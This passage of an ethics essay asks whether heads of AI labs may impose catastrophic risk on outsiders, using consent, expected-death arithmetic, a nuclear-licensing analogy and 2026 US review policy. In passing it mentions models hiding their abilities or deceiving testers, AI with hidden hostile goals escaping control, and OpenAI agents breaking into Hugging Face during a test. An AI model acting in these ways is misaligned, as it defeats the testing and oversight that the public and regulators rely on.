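Häggström points out three differences between the cases. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, the possible benefits and losses are both far greater with AI, and the taxi driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks all three give Altman a stronger obligation to hold back than the driver has. The last one clearly does, but the others are less clear, since an unknown risk may turn out to be tiny, and curing a disease is a much better reason to take a risk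 than saving five minutes. Still, if nobody knows how large the risk is, it seems fair to ask the lab to show that it is small before going ahead, and Häggström thinks the labs have failed to do so.

Lab heads could add that they face the danger too. This suggests that they are sincere, but being willing to risk their own lives doesn't entitle them to risk other people's.

Häggström doubts that the labs could solve the problem by asking everyone for consent. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping other patients from having theirs, but if everyone could veto AI, one refusal would stop it for the whole world. The same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects. If a refusal doesn't stop the project, the person who refused faces the danger anyway. Häggström cites Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks we shouldn't call such an arrangement informed consent because it "leaves individuals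 without the right to opt out".

He therefore calls for democratic consent, which would require elections centred on AI risk and voters who understood it. He saw neither in 2025. The public has paid much more attention since, but no national electorate has decided the question. If one did, the people who voted against AI would not have consented. They might have to accept the result because the vote was fair, but then the permission would come from their government's authority over them and would not extend to people in other countries.

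### What Häggström's figures assume

Häggström also asks how small the risk would have to be. If releasing a model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. This is an average, since the release would kill either everyone or no one. Häggström thinks the figure deserves serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The figure also leaves out future generations. Counting them could raise the total to 10 billion, but he considers this a detour when so many living people are in danger.

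The same risk looks smaller from one person's point of view. US transport officials value preventing a death at $13 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death amounts to a $13 loss for each person. Many users would think a good AI model was worth more than $13, though someone who never used it might gain nothing. A 2 per cent risk would amount to a $260,000 loss each, and probably more, because people usually want much more compensation per unit of risk when the risk is large.

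The figure of 2 per cent comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called it his "Faust parameter". It was the risk of extinction he was willing to accept from AI development as a whole, because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If 2 per cent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every rival's models, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely than not be extinct. This is also correct, since the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power of *n*, which is about 82 per cent after ten releases and falls below half at the thirty-fifth. Five labs that each released three models a year would reach thirty-five releases in under two and a half years.

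The calculation assumes that every release carries a 2 per cent risk, regardless of how earlier ones turned out. Suppose instead that the danger depends mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods give AI hidden hostile goals. Then each harmless release is some evidence that the next will be harmless too, and the total risk might stay close to 2 per cent. But if each model is more capable than the last, the risk could grow with every release. In either case, limiting the risk from each release doesn't guarantee a limit on the total, and no lab can limit the total by itself.

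### Fair play and liability to harm

A fair-play defence would work only if people had willingly accepted the benefits of a fair scheme and the danger were a reasonable share of its burdens. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with her tax return has accepted a benefit and owes the subscription fee, but it would be strange if this also obliged her to tolerate a risk to her children's lives. The benefits that lab heads stress most, such as cures for major diseases, lie largely in the future, so people can't have accepted them yet.

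Fair play works better between labs. One that has hired away its rivals' researchers can hardly complain when they hire away its own.

People are liable to be harmed only if they have done something to forfeit their claim to safety, and hardly any outsiders have. A rival who races recklessly may be liable to some countermeasures, such as losing her supply of chips. But an AI that escaped human control would endanger everyone, including people who had nothing to do with the race. Citizens of an authoritarian state keep their claim to safety even if their rulers might build AI first.

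### Opponents without a referee

In a trial, two lawyers argue opposing sides and a judge enforces the rules on both. To use the same defense as a lawyer, the head of an AI lab would need rivals whose work offset the danger from hers and an authority that could stop any of the labs.

Rival labs do offset some dangers. Amodei argues that well-directed AI will be among our best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a model that can find a flaw in a program can often help to fix it. But if one lab loses control of a superintelligence, it may not help that another lab was close to building one. Labs that hurry also put pressure on their rivals to hurry, unlike a prosecutor, whose zeal offsets some of the defence lawyer's.

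The AI race also has no adequate referee. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people signed a letter, circulated among the staff of frontier labs, stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Someone who signed that letter can hardly claim that a referee already keeps the race safe.

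In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies accepted internal controls, audits and board oversight. Independent auditors could be a real improvement, but the accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding version with strong penalties would be much closer to a referee.

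### Licensed operators of dangerous plants

A better comparison for a lab head is the manager of a nuclear power station, whom the law allows to impose some risk on everyone who lives nearby. Most of them never agreed to it, but few people think she wrongs them if the station is well run, partly because she has a licence. Someone who secretly built an equally safe reactor would be acting wrongly. So the manager's role seems to carry a permission to impose risks on outsiders.

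The permission depends on what the licensing system does for the people put at risk. In the United States, a regulator examines a reactor before it starts up, people who live nearby can ask for a hearing, inspectors can have it shut down, and the industry has to carry insurance for victims. Under safety goals the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, the risk that an accident at the plant will quickly kill someone living nearby should be no more than a thousandth of the risk of accidental death that people ordinarily face. That target is about one in two million a year.

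A lab head with a similar licence would have a good answer to her fellow citizens, because a public body would have considered the danger, set a limit and checked that she kept to it, and could stop her if she didn't. The licence would also set her apart from an unlicensed engineer, so her position would resemble the jailer's.

The size of the risk would still be an obstacle. Hubinger estimates at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, which is about 1 per cent a year, or 20,000 times the goal for a reactor. Even if his estimate is a thousand times too high, the risk is still about twenty times that goal. Axios observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10 per cent risk of disaster from a plane or a drug.

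A regulator would also find it hard to check whether a lab was keeping to the limit. Engineers can test a pump many times and estimate how often it will fail. But as Häggström points out, testers can't try every situation an AI model will meet, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from them. They also have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

### Government review in 2026

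The US government now reviews some frontier models before their release. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this builds "the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need", because the government will be able to measure when a model has become dangerous.

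But the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing. Just Security notes that Trump would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement lawfully, and the order invokes none. The tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or the loss of human control. They also take place shortly before release, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

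The government acted much more forcefully ten days later, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department secretly wrote to Anthropic and told it to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from everywhere. The article also questions whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions about three weeks later.

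OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, until the government approved a wider launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the government's review is voluntary "in name only".

A lab head could reply that she has the licence she needs, because the government can stop a model it thinks dangerous and has shown that it will. That meets one condition for a licence, and Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing regime, because the government acted arbitrarily and after the fact.

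The public also can't read the rules. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November officials declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), the only companies that have read the framework are big ones. The largest labs therefore know review terms that are hidden from the people their models might endanger.

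The government's approval of a model for release also does not mean that it accepted a risk of extinction on the public's behalf. To accept that risk, it would have had to consider it, and nothing it has published shows that it did. In June the Commerce Department was trying to keep foreigners from using the models, which is different from protecting foreigners from the models.

State laws are at least public. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws make it harder for a lab to abandon its own rules quietly, but California leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

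Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm they cause. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that a lab should have to pay for harm its carelessness causes, even if it has obeyed every AI regulation. This is a good rule for harms a company can afford to pay for. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any lab is worth, and no one would be alive to bring a lawsuit after human extinction.

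If Congress filled these gaps with a published limit, independent inspectors and a right to a hearing, the head of an American lab could give Americans roughly the answer that the reactor's manager can give her neighbours. But the lab head still couldn't give that answer to a farmer in Kenya, who has no vote or right to a hearing in the United States.

The physicists who prepared the first nuclear test, in July 1945, had a similar problem. Some worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists found this very unlikely, but as Häggström notes, they still called further work on the question "highly desirable" in their report. We now know that it couldn't have happened, but the people in charge didn't know that then. They had the US government's authority, but that government had no authority to accept the risk for the rest of the world.

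An agreement among many governments could come closer to justifying such a risk. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline that the two countries would use to report AI incidents to each other. It would help them respond to accidents, but it wouldn't give either country's people a say in what the other's labs build.

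### Duties and discretion

It is much easier to show that leading a lab adds duties than that it adds permissions. When the head of a lab promises outside audits, she limits her own freedom and takes nothing from outsiders, so she doesn't need their agreement. She also has duties because she knows more about her models than the public does and can stop a training run. An engineer who finds that a model has been deceiving its testers should report it, but the head of the lab should make sure somebody investigates, and hold the model back if necessary.

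The head of a lab may answer that her job leaves her little choice, because investors and rivals would punish any delay. This is hard to believe, because in 2026 OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in (Kahn 2026). According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause, but the company apparently chose to do so.

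In September, Amodei called for companies and democratic governments to control the pace of AI together. Two months later, he announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the company wanted to improve its security and alignment first, and that no safety incident prompted the decision.

These short delays don't show that a lab could stop for two years and keep its investors, or that its board would keep a leader who tried. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". If competition did make a longer delay impossible, that might partly excuse a lab head, but it wouldn't give her permission.

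Linda Keen could say that the law didn't let her consider the patients who needed isotopes, but no law stops the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI from considering the people their models endanger. As directors of public benefit corporations, they are supposed to do so. They have also shown that they can delay training for safety. So if they go ahead with a dangerous model, they can't say that the job required it.
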